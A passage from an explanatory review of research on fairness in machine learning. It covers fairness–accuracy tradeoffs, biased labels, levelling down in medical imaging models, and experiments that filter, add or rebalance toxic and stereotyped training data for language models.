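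The theorem applies only to a predictor that already makes the best use of the available information, which real models do not. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, notes that other researchers have improved fairness and accuracy together by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had. A fairness penalty can also improve accuracy by making a model less likely to memorise quirks of its training data.

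### When the records are wrong

Accuracy in these calculations means agreement with the recorded outcome, which may differ from what the decision-maker cares about. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) call the qualities a decision should depend on the "construct space" and the available measurements the "observed space". For example, a college may want to admit students with ability and perseverance, but it has only grades, test scores and questionnaires.

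Anyone who infers the qualities from the measurements has to make an assumption. One is "what you see is what you get", the assumption that the data describe people roughly as they are. Another is "we're all equal", the assumption that the groups have roughly the same distribution of the quality, so any large difference between them in the data comes from the way people were measured. Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading of the second assumption. On this reading, the groups may really differ, but the college should disregard the difference because its causes, such as bad schools, were outside the applicants' control.

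Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 500 of whom are qualified, but an unfair assessor has recorded 200 of the qualified people in Group 2 as unqualified. The table compares three ways of selecting people. The last accepts everyone recorded as qualified, then adds 200 others from Group 2 at random to equalise the selection rates.

| | Agreement with the record | Agreement with the truth | Selected in Group 1 | Selected in Group 2 |
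|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge of the truth | 90% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Model that copies the record | 100% | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Copying plus 200 people at random | 90% | 86% | 50% | 50% |

The model that copies the record is the one making mistakes, but when both are measured against the record, the perfect judge seems to give up ten points of accuracy for demographic parity. An audit of error rates would also mislead. It would show no errors for the copying model, but it would show a false positive rate of 29% in Group 2 and zero in Group 1 for the perfect judge, because the judge accepts 200 of the 700 people in Group 2 whom the record lists as unqualified.

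The last row shows that equal selection rates don't always help. Only about 57 of the 200 randomly chosen people would be qualified, so this method is less accurate than copying the record. Equal selection rates bring a model closer to the truth only if the model has some information that helps it find the people the assessor misjudged.

The record also cannot show which assumption is correct, however much data it contains. If Group 2 really had 300 qualified members and the assessor made no mistakes, the record would be exactly the same. But the copying model would then be perfect, and anyone who selected 500 people from Group 2 would accept at least 200 unqualified ones. According to Friedler and colleagues, if the groups do differ and a decision-maker wrongly treats them as equal, members of the better-performing group are harmed because they get worse decisions than less able people in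 the other group.

Evidence from outside the record can help. Arrests are an imperfect measure of offending, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research finding that the racial distribution of arrests for violent offences matches what victims report and what offenders say about themselves. This supports using arrests for violent offences as a measure, but not arrests for minor ones. For the American health-care program, researchers could compare its cost-based scores with patients' actual health.

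True labels are rarely available, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) simulated them in *Unlocking Fairness*. They invented some datasets and built others from the COMPAS data by treating the recorded rearrests as the truth and then corrupting some of the labels, depending on the person's group. They trained all but one comparison model on the corrupted labels, some of them with methods meant to equalise selection rates. The fairer models scored better than the ordinary one when judged by the true labels, and their advantage grew as the corruption increased, but they sometimes scored worse when judged by the corrupted labels.

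Wick and colleagues made the groups equal by design in these tests, so the results show what happens if "we're all equal" is true, but not how often it is. They also ran a version that kept the real difference in rearrest rates between the groups in the COMPAS data. In that version, the fairness methods made the models less accurate at low levels of corruption, even when measured against the true labels, and helped only when the corruption was severe.

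They then made the training sample unrepresentative by leaving out some of the positive examples from one group. Two of the three fairness methods overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. The third did not, because it also used data on people whose outcomes nobody had recorded, and those data reflected the undistorted population. One of the two methods that failed was reweighing, a form of rebalancing. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined the study and concluded instead that reweighing does correct for an unrepresentative sample but not for biased labels. A developer would therefore need to know which kind of bias the data contain before choosing a remedy.

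### Four public programmes

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured how much fairness reduced accuracy in four settings where there is only enough help for some of those who need it. They had worked with government agencies on the first three. For the fourth, they used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers raise money for classroom supplies.

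| Setting | Places available | Outcome to predict | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people | Jail booking within a year | 12% | Race |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | 500 properties | Violation within a year | 43% | Neighbourhood income |
| Support for pupils in San Salvador, El Salvador | 10,000 pupils | Not returning to school next year | 25% | Age relative to school grade |
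| Advice for fundraising teachers | 1,000 projects | Not fully funded within four months | 24% | School poverty |

The fairness criterion was an equal true positive rate, meaning that people in need should have the same chance of getting help whatever their group. Without correction, the rate in Johnson County was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity between groups reached 250%. Rodolfa and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each group to equalize the rates, kept the number of places the same, and tested the result on data from a later period.

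The correction greatly reduced the disparities. The share of places that went to people who actually had the predicted outcome changed by at most one percentage point in all four settings. None of the changes was statistically significant (*p*-values between 0.47 and 0.84), but this does not prove that there was no loss, especially in El Salvador, which had only five test periods. Still, a loss of under one point would matter little to most agencies.

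These findings are compatible with the threshold theorem, which shows that fairness can reduce accuracy but not by how much. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because places were scarce. When a programme can help only the people at highest risk, those just below the cutoff need help nearly as often as those just above it, so swapping some of them has little effect on accuracy. In San Salvador the model chose about 3% of pupils, whereas the Broward County rules detained 30% of defendants. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where programmes have more places, or where the data predict the outcome much less well for one group than for another. They did not test either explanation.

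This study also measured accuracy as agreement with the records, so the Kansas result does not show whether the corrected list better identified the people who needed help.

### Levelling down

These four programmes had a fixed number of places, so a place that one group lost went to another. When the number isn't fixed, a developer can also close a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this "levelling down" and argues that common fairness methods encourage it.

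Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Suppose 100 people in each group will develop the disease, and the system catches 80 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients. The developer first flags more Black patients in borderline cases, which raises the number caught to 70 but causes some unnecessary scans. Flagging still more would cause more false alarms than the hospital will accept. The developer can still equalise the true positive rates by removing flags from borderline white patients until the system catches only 70 white patients with the disease. This leaves ten more people with undetected cancer and doesn't help any Black patients.

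Levelling down happens because parity requires two numbers to be equal without specifying what they should be. A system that selects nobody satisfies demographic parity, as does one that selects everybody. Developers usually choose the most accurate model among those that come close enough to parity. Changing the least confident predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such predictions, so the most accurate way to reach parity is to raise one group's rate and lower the other's until they meet. Raising only the worse-served group's rate would mean changing predictions made with higher confidence.

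Mittelstadt and colleagues demonstrated the pattern with sample code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In their examples, the disadvantaged group's results improved and the advantaged group's got worse. This is less damning than the cancer example, since one group benefited. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and others in which most fairness methods reduced the average true positive rate of every group. Developers can easily overlook such losses if they report only the gap between groups. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) therefore recommends also publishing the average performance and each group's results.

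Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead, such as catching at least 80% of cancers. This avoids levelling down but still reduces accuracy. In the example, the system would have to flag many more Black patients who do not have cancer, which is reasonable if a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. The argument is weaker where a false alarm is a serious harm, as in bail decisions.

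### Evidence from medical images

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, found an extreme case of levelling down. They trained models to recognise X-rays with no sign of disease and added a penalty for violating equalized odds. As they increased the penalty's weight, the gaps in error rates between ethnic groups shrank to zero, but overall performance fell for every group and the scores became less well calibrated. None of the methods they tried for helping the worst-served group did better than balancing the training data so that each group appeared equally often.

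The labels were also poor. A program had produced them from radiologists' written reports. When a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the program labelled as showing no disease, only 64.1% of the labels were correct. Label quality did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst. Label errors may therefore account for some of the apparent age gap. Zhang and colleagues say that researchers cannot work out from the images and labels alone how such biases arose.

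Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, got more encouraging results with 3,456 models trained on one of the same X-ray collections. With ordinary training, a model's miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some fairness methods closed this gap while leaving the models about as good at ranking patients with the condition above those without it. But when recognising healthy X-rays, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, as one would expect from Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem.

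Fairness at one hospital often did not carry over to others. Yang and colleagues compared models' fairness gaps on the original data with their gaps on data from elsewhere, for 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. In five of them, the models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. The models that remained fair were often those whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' demographics.

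Newer tests check directly for levelling down. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, looked for methods that narrow the gap without making any group worse off than under an ordinary model. They used seven image datasets, including two of skin disease, and tuned the ordinary model carefully. Most specialised fairness methods did not reliably beat it, which suggests that some earlier claims of success came from comparisons with badly tuned models. Data augmentation, which trains the model on altered versions of the images, often improved both fairness and accuracy. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (2026) reports similar gains in both from adding artificial X-rays to the training data.

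Knowing which group people belong to also helps reduce bias. *FairNet* (2025) describes a method that corrects a model's predictions when it detects likely bias. As the share of training examples with group labels rose from 0.1% to 100%, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 82.1% to 86.2%, while overall accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 95.9%. A model can have high overall accuracy and still have large gaps between groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a leading chest X-ray model on five datasets and found that it missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. The model's accuracy was at expert level, but its gaps between groups were consistently larger than the radiologists'.

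## Experiments that remove harmful text before training

Many developers try to keep a language model from learning abuse and prejudice by deleting such text before pretraining. To test a filter, researchers train one model on the full collection and another on what the filter leaves, then compare the two. Each comparison requires training a new model, so most researchers use small ones. In these experiments, models trained on the filtered text usually write less abusive text. The results differ much more on the side effects and on whether filtering still helps after post-training.

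### Early results

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They then trained the same design on three filtered versions of C4. They filtered C4 with Perspective API, a widely used classifier whose score estimates the probability that readers would find a text toxic. They had each model continue thousands of prompts, 25 times each, and counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5.

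| Documents deleted | Share of C4 kept | Toxic continuation, harmless prompts | Toxic continuation, toxic prompts | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Under the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic text, which means that *q* typically fell by about 16%. On the most toxic text, loss rose by 0.9, so *q* typically fell by about 59%. Some of the increase may come from training on 78% fewer documents. Overall, the most heavily filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model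 less than a third of its size.

The damage was also uneven. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, but the filtered model predicted those about actresses less well than those about male actors. Filtering did the most damage to predictions of text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about any other ethnic group in the test. Tweets in African-American English were already harder to predict than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. But filtering also made the model's continuations of prompts in African-American English less toxic. Human raters judged about 11% of the unfiltered model's continuations toxic and only 2% of the filtered model's, though they rated only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect.

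Welbl and colleagues also found that the classifier became less reliable as they filtered more. After strong filtering, human raters considered most of the continuations that still scored high to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. Lowering the score further might therefore mostly remove mentions of gay people.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) reported the same pattern in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, using methods that leave the pretraining data unchanged. They either trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic comments or used a classifier or a second model to influence which words it produced. They measured the harm by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless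 tweets that mentioned a minority. The unmodified model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and another method raised that ratio to almost 400 at its strongest setting.

Xu and colleagues blame the labels that teach these methods what is toxic. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as offensive, and many abusive comments target minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" occur unusually often in the toxic examples. A classifier trained on these labels treats the words themselves as evidence of toxicity, and a pretraining filter that relies on it will make the same mistakes. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found in *What Are They Filtering Out?* that filters do reduce the representation of vulnerable groups in the data.

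Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, the largest of the early studies. Filtering out toxic documents made the models write less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising toxic language and at answering questions on a range of subjects. These losses remained even after the researchers trained every model further on the test tasks. Filtering out low-quality text made the models both more capable and more toxic.

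Toxic text can be well written. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores had better text quality than those with low scores. Books were the most toxic of the sources they compared and among the highest in quality. The researchers also tried deleting the *least* toxic documents, which helped with some tasks.

Meta decided against aggressive filtering for Llama 2, the model family it released in 2023. According to *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), a classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents in its pretraining data as toxic. Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), gives three reasons for leaving such text in:

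- A model that has seen it may do better at more tasks, including the detection of hate speech.
- There is less risk of accidentally filtering out some demographic groups.
- Models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples in post-training to become reasonably safe.

On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, 21% to 26% of the answers from Meta's base models were toxic, depending on model size, which was no better than most competing models. Meta suspected that this was a drawback of filtering the training data only lightly, and said that developers should add safeguards before deploying the base models.

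### The StereoSet score

Toxicity classifiers detect rude and abusive language, so they can miss a politely worded stereotype. Researchers often measure stereotypes with StereoSet, a collection of sentences, each with a gap and three options for filling it. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Zheng and colleagues give the example "Todd was white and ___", for which the stereotypical option is "racist", the anti-stereotypical one is "inclusive", and the unrelated one is "notebook".

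The stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model gives the stereotypical option a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one. A score of 50 is neutral. Above 50, the model leans towards stereotypes, and below 50 it leans against them, which also counts as a bias. A second number, the language modelling score, is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a meaningful option above the unrelated one. StereoSet combines the two:

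combined score = language modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50.

For example, the small model TinyBERT has a stereotype score of 54.7 and a language modelling score of 78.7, so its combined score is 78.7 × (100 − 54.7) / 50 = 71.3. A perfect model would score 100.

A model that treats groups alike will get a stereotype score of 50, but so will one that has learned too little about language to pick up any stereotypes and effectively chooses at random. A model could also score 50 by strongly favoring stereotypes in half the examples and counter-stereotypes equally strongly in the rest. The score doesn't measure how high the options' probabilities are, either. A model that gives "racist" and "inclusive" equal probability as descriptions of Todd is neutral by this measure, even if both probabilities are high merely because he is white.

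More capable models also tend to have higher stereotype scores. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, compared models' performance with their average bias score on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a similar test that uses pairs of whole sentences. The correlation was 0.83 across nine models trained on very little text and 0.75 across 16 standard ones. Any filter that makes a model worse at language may therefore seem to reduce its bias.

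### Deleting toxic sentences or rewriting them

Pretraining even the 2018 model BERT takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor, so Trhlik and colleagues used a related model that takes about 30. Its training data contain 100 million words, roughly as many as a child encounters by the age of 13, from sources such as children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and transcripts of adults talking to children. Classifiers still marked 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of these and agreed with the label for the vast majority.

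They then trained models on three altered versions of the data:

- Deleting all the toxic sentences clearly reduced bias and slightly harmed performance.
- Having a larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences slightly improved performance but barely reduced bias.
- Deleting equally many harmless sentences harmed performance as much as deleting the toxic ones, but did not reduce bias as much.

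The last version makes the experiment persuasive. If removing toxic sentences had reduced bias only by leaving less data and a weaker model, removing harmless sentences would have reduced it by the same amount.

Trhlik and colleagues suggest that rewriting worked poorly because the larger model brought its own style and biases into the data. The instructions may also have contributed, because they required the larger model to remove the toxicity without changing the meaning. An insulting generalisation about a group could therefore remain in the data as a polite one. If this explanation is right, the stereotype raised the bias score more than the rude words did.

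The deletion result calls for caution because the researchers did not repeat the experiment from several random starting points. They did so for a separate gender-swapping experiment and got similar results each time. The model also only fills gaps in sentences and cannot hold a conversation. When the researchers applied established debiasing methods to already trained models, the small model's bias and performance changed in nearly the same way as BERT's (a correlation of 0.98). This supports using it as a stand-in for BERT, but BERT is tiny by today's standards. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using such models to find promising methods and then testing those methods on larger models.

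### Removing stereotypes about one group

A fall in the average bias score can hide a rise for some groups. Zheng and colleagues looked for such side effects by altering the text of English Wikipedia for one group at a time. They deleted stereotypes about the group, deleted every mention of it, or swapped it with another group. The groups were women, men, Black people, white people, Christians and Muslims. They trained TinyBERT (14 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million) from scratch on the altered text, and also used it to train finished models further.

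The cleaning usually helped the target group. When Zheng and colleagues deleted stereotypical sentences and trained from scratch on the full Wikipedia text, the target's score moved closer to 50 in all 12 combinations of group and model. Deleting every mention of the group moved the score closer to 50 in 10 of the 12. In the other two, TinyBERT's scores for women and men overshot 50, falling from just under 52 to 47.8 and 45.9.

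Other groups' scores also changed. The table gives StereoSet scores before and after three of the interventions. The scores in the last column come from further training a finished model, the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

| Group | TinyBERT: stereotypes about men deleted | GPT-2: stereotypes about women deleted | Llama 2: all mentions of women deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 51.5 → 51.9 | 56.3 → 55.8 | 70.7 → 66.3 |
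| Men | 51.8 → 49.6 | 57.0 → 57.8 | 65.5 → 65.0 |
| Black people | 53.2 → 56.5 | 55.6 → 55.1 | 64.1 → 65.4 |
| White people | 53.4 → 53.6 | 54.1 → 54.3 | 67.7 → 65.1 |
| Christians | 60.2 → 60.2 | 60.3 → 53.1 | 69.8 → 71.0 |
| Muslims | 64.3 → 60.8 | 56.0 → 57.6 | 59.5 → 55.5 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise the harmful shifts, but their figures show more helpful ones. In the 12 models trained from scratch without the stereotypical sentences, 38 of the 60 scores for groups that were not the target moved closer to 50, 21 moved further away and one stayed the same. A developer could not have predicted which scores would move in which direction. When the researchers gave TinyBERT extra training on text with Black and white people swapped, its score for men went from 51.5 to 45.8, although the swap did not change references to men. The researchers looked for an explanation in how the models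 distribute attention among the words of a sentence, but this had barely changed.

Some of these shifts may not come from the cleaning. Zheng and colleagues trained each model only once, and two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. They also had no comparison in which random sentences were deleted, which Trhlik and colleagues did include. For the TinyBERT models trained from scratch on the full text, the "before" score comes from the publicly released TinyBERT, which was produced in a different training run. Zheng and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about the direction of the changes and do not claim statistical significance.

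The choice of benchmark can reverse a result. On StereoSet, the released TinyBERT showed strong stereotypes about Christians (60.2) and Muslims (64.3). On the religion questions in CrowS-Pairs, it scored 46.7, a slight lean against stereotypes. After the researchers deleted stereotypes about Christians, the StereoSet scores improved to 57.7 and 61.4, while the CrowS-Pairs score worsened to 62.9. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 sentence pairs about religion, so different results on 17 of them account for the whole change. Trhlik and colleagues also found that the two benchmarks agree only loosely across models, and they cite earlier research in which such scores poorly predicted bias in practical tasks.

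### The case for keeping toxic text

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should sometimes add toxic text to training data. The researchers trained one-billion-parameter OLMo models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They trained two models at each proportion of 4chan text, from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. Every model received the same amount of clean C4 text.

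The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose to 20%. But they also became better at recognising toxic text, and their toxicity became easier to remove. The main removal method was steering. The researchers find directions in the model's internal representations that separate toxic from harmless text, then push its internal activity along those directions, away from toxicity, as the model generates text.

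Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If *v* and *w* are the directions for two concepts, each of length one, their overlap is |*v* · *w*|. A concept's entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept. Suppose *v* stands for toxicity, *w* stands for medical vocabulary, and their overlap is 0.8. Reducing the activity along *v* by 10 units then also shifts it by 8 units along *w*, which makes the model less toxic but worse at medicine. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only 2 units. On this account, concepts that appear often in the training data get more distinct directions, while rare concepts have to share theirs with more common ones.

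The researchers first tested the idea on a toy model with 12 artificial features and four dimensions. A feature that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell towards the average of the other features as they added more examples of it. In the real models, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of each of the 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none. However, the model with 4chan text had more highly accurate heads, which matters because steering used only the best 30. This fits the explanation, but the researchers did not measure entanglement directly in the real models.

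The next table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and with 10% 4chan text. The toxicity scores are for ToxiGen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. A higher loss means the model is worse at ordinary prediction.

| Intervention | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
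| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Comparing the models at the same steering strength favors the 4chan model, because medium and strong steering worsened its predictions more than the clean model's. Comparing them at similar loss is fairer, and the 4chan model still does better. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its loss was much lower. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where weak steering of the 4chan model gave about the same toxicity as medium steering of the clean model (20.1 and 20.4), again at a lower loss.

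Steering worked best with 10% 4chan text. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean model. For training on preferred answers, 10% and 15% worked about equally well. The benefit nearly disappeared with ordinary training on example answers, where 10% 4chan text lowered toxicity only from 39.3 to 37.6. Li and colleagues say that developers need to find the right amount by experiment, and they leave open how it depends on model size.

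These results support the third of Meta's reasons, that models which have seen toxic text are easier to make safe. They don't show that such models have fewer stereotypes, because Li and colleagues measured only toxicity. They measured it with Perspective API, which tends to misclassify mentions of minorities as abuse. Posts on 4chan also differ from C4 pages in more than toxicity, and the researchers didn't run a comparison with harmless forum posts. The benefit depends on post-training or steering, so anyone who downloads the base model and uses it unchanged gets the more toxic version.

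### Whether bias resembles a field of knowledge

Filters can be highly effective when they target a subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving everything else. Medical knowledge was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. They used a classifier to mark individual medical words in context instead of discarding whole documents. In the most effective version, they replaced each marked word with a placeholder during training.

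The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and the filter worked better on larger ones. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Deleting whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. On two medical exams, the filtered models did little better than guessing. They did slightly worse in biology than unfiltered models, and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

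Rathi and Radford suspect that their results extend to "fuzzy" characteristics of a model, which would include toxicity. Like text on a subject such as medicine, openly abusive text makes up a small share of most collections, and much of it contains recognisable words. But models trained without medical text were still easy to teach to refuse medical questions, whereas Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that models trained with little toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford think refusal was easy to teach because a model can tell words it has been trained on from words it has not. That doesn't work for toxicity, because insults consist largely of words that also occur in harmless text.

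Filtering also depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker. People find it far harder to agree on what is toxic than on what is medical. The raters in Welbl and colleagues' study had an agreement score of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Rathi and Radford's remedy for a poor classifier is to delete more text and train a larger model, which can learn the wanted material from what remains. But even in their experiment, heavier filtering made the models worse across the board. Deleting more text with a toxicity filter would also remove more text by and about minorities, which seems to be what hurt Welbl and colleagues' most heavily filtered model.

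Stereotypes are even less like a subject that can be filtered out. The sentence "The nurse said she would be late" is harmless, and a good classifier would not flag it. A model learns to associate nurses with women because, across thousands of such sentences, "she" appears more often than "he". Deleting all of them would remove much of what the model could learn about nurses. Deleting just enough to even out the pronouns would be rebalancing, which requires a decision about the right proportions rather than a list of bad sentences. Filters are therefore a plausible remedy for explicit hatred and for sentences that state a stereotype outright, but a poor one for associations spread across ordinary text.

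### Why the results differ

The experiments changed very different amounts of text and measured different things.

| Study | Change to the data | Parameters | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues | Deleted 15% to 78% of documents | 1.4 billion | Toxicity; prediction of text by and about minorities |
| Longpre and colleagues | Deleted documents above various toxicity scores | 1.5 billion | Toxicity; question answering; toxicity detection |
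| Trhlik and colleagues | Deleted or rewrote 3.39% of sentences | Smaller than a standard BERT in training cost | Average stereotype score |
| Zheng and colleagues | Deleted or swapped text about particular groups | 14 million to 7 billion | Stereotype score of each group |
| Li and colleagues | Added up to 25% toxic text | 1 billion | Toxicity before and after steering or post-training |
| Rathi and Radford | Removed medical words or documents | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medical and other knowledge |

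Trhlik and colleagues recommend deleting toxic text, based on stereotypes they measured in models without any post-training. Li and colleagues recommend adding toxic text, but they found a benefit only after an intervention. Despite the apparent conflict, both findings are compatible with the view that filtering improves the base model and makes later correction harder. To settle the question for stereotypes, researchers would have to train models with and without toxic text, give both the same post-training, and compare the stereotypes that remain.

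Trhlik and colleagues' findings differ from those of Zheng and colleagues partly because of averaging. Trhlik and colleagues deleted toxic sentences regardless of whom they were about and reported a single bias score for all groups, which could hide the kind of shifts that Zheng and colleagues describe. The amount of deleted text probably explains much of the difference in side effects. Removing 3.39% of sentences reduced performance only slightly, while Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter discarded more than three quarters of the documents.

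The largest gap in this evidence is the shortage of tests on large models. Apart from Llama 2, none of the models tested has more than two billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have. Rathi and Radford's filter had a stronger effect on larger models, but they warn that this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might need only the few examples that slip through, or examples it finds with a search tool while in use, to learn what the filter was meant to remove.

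## Experiments that rebalance data or erase bias from trained models

Rebalancing and concept erasure can reach associations spread across ordinary text, which filters mostly miss. Both usually improve the metric they target, but bias often survives in other features that correlate with group membership.

### Reweighting the examples

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) explains reweighting with an example of ten job applicants. The employer hired four of the five men and two of the five women, so a model trained on these records would learn to select men more often.

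If hiring had nothing to do with sex, each combination of sex and outcome would have a predictable frequency. Half of the applicants are women and the employer hired 60% of all applicants, so hired women should make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the records. They actually make up 20%. Giving each of them a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 brings their total up to the expected level. For any group *g* and outcome *y*, the weight is the expected frequency divided by the observed one:

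weight(*g*, *y*) = P(G = *g*) × P(Y = *y*) / P(G = *g* and Y = *y*).

| | Observed number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hired | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Men, hired | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With these weights, the two hired women count as three people and the three rejected women as two, so the women's hiring rate is 60%, the same as the men's. During training, the program multiplies its error on each applicant by that applicant's weight, so a mistake about the one rejected man counts twice as much as usual. This method does not change the records. Kamiran and Calders also tried relabelling the most promising rejected women as hired and the least promising hired men as rejected.

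One test of reweighting methods used American census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of high earners was 19 percentage points higher among men than among women, and an ordinary model predicted high earnings more often for men, by 16.5 points. A variant of reweighting that duplicates or drops whole records, starting with borderline cases, cut this gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Plain reweighting gave a somewhat worse combination of accuracy and equality. Some loss of accuracy was to be expected, because men did earn more in the records used to measure it.

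### How bias survives through proxies

A simpler remedy is to delete the column that records a person's sex, but Kamiran and Calders found that this works unreliably. In a model predicting who had a prestigious job from Dutch census data, it cut the gap between men and women from 34.9 to 17.9 points. In the American data, the gap went from 16.5 to 16.7 points. The American records also list each person's role in the family, such as husband or wife, so a model can infer sex without the deleted column.

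A feature that carries information about group membership in this way is a proxy. Kamiran and Calders call the result the redlining effect, after the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Deleting the proxies as well usually reduced the gap further but also reduced accuracy, because the same features help predict the outcome.

Reweighting doesn't always solve the problem either, as the ten applicants show. Three of the women applied for jobs in education, and the employer rejected all three. No man applied for such a job. A model that sees only the type of job and predicts the more common outcome for each type will reject everyone in education and accept everyone else, which means all five men and two of the five women. Reweighting doesn't change these predictions. It removes the overall link between sex and hiring, but women still apply for different jobs from men, and applicants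 for those jobs still get rejected. Whether that counts as discrimination depends on why the employer rejected the three women, which the table doesn't record.

### Balancing pictures and captions

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tried to balance the proxies too. They trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions, and measured two kinds of bias. A model has representation bias if it favours "man" or "woman" when a picture gives no evidence of either. It has association bias if it links an occupation more strongly with one sex than with the other.

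The researchers balanced the data by dropping about 10% of the picture–caption pairs, chosen to even out the numbers of men and women and to break the link between sex and occupation. In a second version, they also broke the link between sex and proxies such as computers and briefcases. Otherwise, a model might still associate pilots with men because cockpits resemble machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

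Balancing reduced both kinds of bias. Adding the proxies reduced representation bias further, but left more association bias than balancing without them did. The researchers think the extra conditions conflicted with the original ones, since no selection of pairs could satisfy them all.

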